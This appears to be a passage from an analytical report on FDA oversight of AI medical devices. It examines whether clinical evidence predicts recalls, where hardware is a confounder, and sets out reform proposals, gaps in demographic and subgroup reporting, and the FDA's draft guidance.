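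Hardware is a bigger problem for the finding. Among the 903 devices in Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 14 of 664 software-only products (2.1%) and 29 of 239 products that included hardware (12.1%). Scanners can have mechanical faults, and testing an algorithm would not prevent a recall over a faulty lock or the wrong grease. If makers of scanners also report fewer clinical studies, devices without studies will have more recalls even if studies do nothing to prevent them.

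A hypothetical calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 65% of the software-only products and 30% of the hardware products had a reported study, and that studies had no influence on recalls. At the recall rates above, companies would still recall about 3.5% of the devices with a study and 6.3% of those without.

Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year of clearance and type of company, but not for hardware. They found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, and suggested that investors might be pushing for faster launches. Hardware could also explain part of this difference, because several of the big scanner makers are publicly traded.

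Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did account for hardware. They used the same 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. The raw recall rates resemble Lee's result: 2.6% for devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% for devices whose makers said they had done none, and 7.2% where the summary gave no information. Most of the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for hardware and many other features. Devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning their rate of recall at any given time was 39% higher. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, a range that includes a slightly lower rate, no difference and a much higher rate. The hazard ratio for hardware was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66.

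The paper nevertheless presents missing study information as a factor that raises the risk of recall. Its authors had decided to count an association as evidence if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it ran in the stated direction. This is a low threshold because it allows up to a one-in-five chance that the direction is wrong.

The adjusted figure could also be too low. The statistical method shrinks weak effects toward zero to avoid false positives when there are more than 30 variables and only 43 recalls. The model also adjusts for problems reported after authorization, such as unexpected results or trouble in use. If limited testing causes these problems and they cause recalls, adjusting for them removes part of the effect of limited testing from the estimate. The study therefore does not settle whether better evidence prevents recalls.

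It is also unclear how many recalls involve the AI. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few that might have affected the AI. Lee and colleagues classed 109 of their 182 recalls as diagnostic or measurement errors, but a bad sensor can also cause measurement errors. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis of radiology devices that linked some recalls and adverse events to software defects.

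A low recall rate is weak evidence that these devices work well, because recalls are a poor measure of inaccurate results, the failure that worries critics most. If a program and the radiologist both miss a tumor, the hospital may never find out, and if it does, it may blame the radiologist. A program that is somewhat less accurate than its maker promised could stay in use for years without a recall. Companies can also fix software through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues could not count.

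### Changing what companies must prove

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could require prospective studies or issue clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. An expiring clearance would let hospitals use a program while its maker studied it in practice. The recall figures are weak support for applying such rules to every AI device, since they may mostly reflect hardware problems. The case is stronger for programs that influence diagnosis or treatment and have never been tested prospectively.

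Kim wants more fundamental change. One option would keep AI under device law but require each new product to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data not used in its training. Under that rule, NeurocareAI could not simply have quoted Lunit's old results, and Ultromics could not have used a breast program as its predicate, because a breast program can't read heart scans. But companies would need access to their competitors' software, and if regulators let each product perform slightly worse than its predicate, accuracy could still decline over successive generations.

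Kim's second option is to regulate medical AI like drugs, which companies also have to test on people because nobody can predict all their effects from their structure. Kim admits that the FDA's drug center lacks expertise in AI and that drug rules would be a poor fit for software that is updated often. Kim therefore prefers a new FDA center for medical AI, which could also maintain shared test data that would let the FDA compare rival programs on the same patients.

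Kim also complains that the existing risk classes are too coarse. Class II includes both software that analyzes snoring and software that assesses strokes. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that suggests a finer scheme, though only for generative AI, which produces new text or images. The scheme would rate a device's risk on two scales: how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The paper also raises the idea of testing a device's competence, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not just the general-purpose model inside it, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

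FDA says on the web page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is not proposing a policy and does not address whether the approaches in the paper would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so these approaches would not affect any of the devices in the audits.

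In its response of October 19, 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, supported the two scales as a guide to managing risk and deciding how much evidence a company needs. It opposed using them to assign devices to a class or pathway, which it said existing law should continue to determine. It also warned that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the categories, and it asked for worked examples to show where a device belongs.

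Under the Chamber's proposal, a company could still use 510(k) and cite a predicate, but the amount of testing would depend on what its device does and how much harm an error could cause. This would address much of the criticism of predicate chains if the FDA made the tests mandatory, as it already has for cancer-diagnosis software.

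## Which patients the devices were tested on

Even a mandatory test may reveal little about patients who differ from the ones in it. A program that catches 95% of collapsed lungs overall could catch fewer in women, children or Black patients. Critics often merge three separate questions: whether a company disclosed whom it tested, whether it reported accuracy for each group, and whether the device is equally accurate for all of them. A company can list its patients' ages without giving accuracy for any age group, and a device may work equally well for everyone even if its maker published nothing on the subject.

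### What companies disclose about their patients

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), which researchers often cite, covered 692 devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, the review found that 3.6% of the public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity (about 25 devices) and 0.9% reported socioeconomic information (about 6). It found no demographic data in 77.9% of the summaries.

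Lin and colleagues read the summaries of almost the same devices and found "demographic characteristics" for only 31 of 691, or 4.5%. Muralidharan and colleagues' figures imply that 22.1% of summaries gave at least some demographic data, but the two teams probably counted different things. Lin and colleagues seem to have counted only summaries that gave race or ethnicity, because they sorted all 31 devices by the share of patients from racial or ethnic minorities. They also found separate accuracy figures for men and women in 49 summaries, which is hard to explain if only 31 gave any demographics. If so, the two audits' counts of summaries that gave race or ethnicity differ by about six devices.

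In another audit, *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), Brewster, Nagy and colleagues checked whether companies gave the ages of the patients in their tests. Almarie and colleagues checked whether the summaries of devices from 2024 reported patients' sex and race or ethnicity.

| Audit | Devices | Share of summaries with the information |
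|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, from 1995 to 2023 | Any demographic data 22.1%, race or ethnicity 3.6%, socioeconomic data 0.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, from 1995 to July 2023 | Race or ethnicity (apparently) 4.5% |
| Brewster and colleagues | 876, from 1995 to March 2024 | Age 27.6% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Sex 43.5%, race or ethnicity 15.5% |

Of the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues audited, 505 had a reported clinical study. RAPS (2025) reports that they found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of those 505 devices and on age subgroups for 23.2%. As shares of all 903 devices, these would be 16.1% for sex and 13.0% for age.

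### Whether disclosure has improved

Almarie and colleagues write that demographic reporting rose from 3.6% in the 1995–2023 devices to 16% in 2024. Both figures are for race or ethnicity, so the comparison is fair, although different teams read the summaries. (The paper's abstract describes the 2024 figure as the share with "demographic data", but 77 of the 168 summaries, or 45.8%, gave sex or race.)

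The 168 devices are only some of the 235 that Alshahrani counted for 2024 using a later version of the FDA's list. Even if no race or ethnicity data were reported for the other 67, the share for 2024 would be 11.1%, three times the earlier figure.

Companies also seem to disclose patients' sex more often than they used to. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*, the health news site STAT looked at 161 AI products that the FDA authorized between 2012 and 2020. Companies disclosed the amount of test data for 73 of them. Of those 73, they gave a gender breakdown for 13 (about 8% of all 161 products) and the patients' race for 7 (about 4%).

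Disclosure has probably improved, but from a very low level, and in 2024 about five in six summaries still omitted race and ethnicity. This may be because companies are testing a wider range of patients than before, or because they are publishing details they used to leave in the confidential file.

### Devices for children

Software can make errors on children because their bodies differ from those of adults. The growth plates in a child's bones, for example, can look like fractures on an X-ray. Brewster and colleagues identified 149 devices whose FDA documents explicitly mention use in patients under 18. Companies gave the ages of their test patients for 54 of these devices. The test data included children for 28 devices and came only from adults for 22.

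The FDA documents don't show whether companies tested the other 99 devices on children. Four of the 99 are among the 54 devices with reported patient ages, but the companies presumably gave only a summary figure, such as an average.

The 22 devices are more troubling than the 99 because their makers described tests that included no children, although the devices are meant for them. This strongly suggests that the makers never gathered evidence on children, though a company may have run another test and left it out of its summary.

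Some of the 22 may also be less worrying than they sound. About 80% of the 149 devices are in radiology, and the researchers did not separate programs that detect disease from scanner features such as noise filters, for which testing on adult images may be nearly enough. For devices, the FDA also counts patients up to the age of 21 as pediatric, so the researchers would class a test on 20-year-olds as adult even though it meets the agency's definition of pediatric.

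For another 435 devices, the FDA documents do not mention children. Brewster and colleagues classed these as authorized for adults only, but doctors could still use them on children.

### Accuracy by subgroup

Few companies report how accurate their device is for each demographic group. Lin and colleagues found such figures for 60 of the 691 devices (8.7%). Of those 60, 49 had figures by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. The share of devices with any such figures rose from 2.5% of those cleared before 2021 (11 of 437) to 19.3% of those cleared in 2021 or later (49 of 254). In 2021 the FDA recommended more transparency and monitoring for bias, which may have encouraged companies to report these figures, though the timing alone can't prove it.

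Most of the missing figures are not in medical journals either. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 published studies that tested radiology AI on sale in the United States or Europe. Of these, 392 gave the number of patients in each group by sex, age or race. Only 77 also gave the product's accuracy for each group, and only 8 did so by race or ethnicity. The odds that a study reported accuracy by subgroup rose by about 4% a year, but the confidence interval ran from a 4% fall to a 13% rise, so newer studies were not clearly better.

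Without separate figures, good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group. Walston and colleagues found that Lunit's chest X-ray software had an average sensitivity of 84% across 27 studies, in which an average of 47% of the patients were women. At that sensitivity, the software misses 16 of every 100 patients with disease. If 47 of those 100 patients were women, and all 16 missed patients were women, the software would catch every case in men but only 31 of 47 (66%) in women. That is the worst case consistent with the overall figure, and nothing suggests that it is true of Lunit's software. The worst case is much worse for smaller groups: if a group makes up 14% of the patients with disease, a program could miss every one of them and still catch 86% of cases overall.

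Reporting patients' demographics doesn't solve this problem, because a group may be too small to show how well the device works for it. Suppose a company tests its program on 300 patients, the median sample in Lin and colleagues' audit, and reports that 10% of them belong to a particular ethnic group. If 30% of those 30 people have the disease, the company has only 9 cases for measuring sensitivity in that group. If the program catches 8 of them, its sensitivity is 89%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to nearly 100%, so the program might miss almost half of the group's cases or almost none.

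Walston and colleagues estimate that it takes 139 patients with the disease in each group to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. If the company in this example enrolled patients without selecting them, it would need about 4,600 in total to find 139 cases in the ethnic group in question. If it used stored scans, it could select more cases from that group. Of 21 datasets used to test tuberculosis software, 14 may have too few cases to compare men and women.

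A company that reports accuracy for a dozen small groups will find some differences by chance. The figures are useful only if the company gives the number of cases and the margin of error for each group. In Walston and colleagues' review, 6 of the 83 studies with subgroup results did not give the number of patients.

### Evidence of unequal accuracy

An authorized device can be less accurate for some patients than for others. NeurocareAI's chest X-ray program raised far more false alarms on images that showed an implanted or other medical device. Much less public evidence exists on whether authorized devices are less accurate for some racial groups.

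*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies. Several found lower sensitivity or more missed disease among minority patients, particularly those who were Black or Hispanic. One, by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), found that chest X-ray algorithms underdiagnosed disease in historically underserved groups. Another found both missed and false diagnoses of glaucoma in such groups. The reviewers did not calculate an average gap because the studies differed too much and often lacked detailed figures.

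Very little of this evidence is about products that the FDA has authorized. The review's criteria allowed only studies of FDA-cleared radiology tools, but the reviewers did not apply them consistently. Five of the 27 studies are about access to care and similar matters, such as emergency department waiting times and the use of prostate MRI, and did not measure the accuracy of any AI. Others are about predicting deaths or detecting sepsis. Two of the studies, the audit by Muralidharan and colleagues and one by Khunte and colleagues, do cover FDA-authorized products, but they examined what companies had reported and not how accurate the devices were for each race.

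The review also cites Koo and colleagues' 2023 study of breast ultrasound software as evidence of lower accuracy for minority patients. Its title begins "Validating racial and ethnic non-bias", which suggests the opposite result. Ojukwu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings don't apply exclusively to FDA-cleared tools, yet a heading in their discussion refers to disparities in the performance of "FDA-Cleared AI Tools in Radiology".

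Other evidence has the same limitation. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies of AI in heart disease, 9 of which found significant differences between racial and ethnic groups. In one comparison, the sensitivities for Black and white patients were 52.6% and 39.6%. If those figures are in the right order, the AI was better at finding disease in Black patients. The Stanford researchers also found gaps in AUC between Black and white patients, but in models they built themselves.

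These studies show that medical AI can be less accurate for some groups, which is a good reason to ask companies for subgroup results. But the studies can't show how often authorized devices have this problem or how large the gaps are.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The agency's main response is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA released in January 2025. It covers what companies should include when they apply to sell an AI device, and how they should design and maintain it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, lists performance validation among the recommended documents and says the draft treats transparency and the reduction of bias as crucial for fair outcomes. The FDA also encourages companies to explain a device's limitations clearly in its labeling. According to Enzai's *FDA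 Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft also has a part on the public summary.

The FDA marks the document "Not for implementation", and even a final version would not bind companies. It could still influence what reviewers ask for when a device type has no special controls for AI.

In April 2025, two major trade associations objected that the FDA's draft guidance partly repeated existing guidance, as McCarty (2025) reported in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*.

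The FDA has also been slow to finish the guidance. In *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list of documents planned by the agency's device center, the final version was only on the B-list, for documents the center will publish if resources permit. It moved up to the top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA published those priorities on October 1, 2026, almost 21 months after the draft, and gave itself another 12 months to meet them.

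Special controls are a stronger tool, and they already require subgroup testing for cancer-diagnosis software. Similar controls for other software that influences diagnosis or treatment would make companies gather this evidence. For outsiders to check it, the FDA would also have to require companies to report the results and the number of cases in each group in the public summary.
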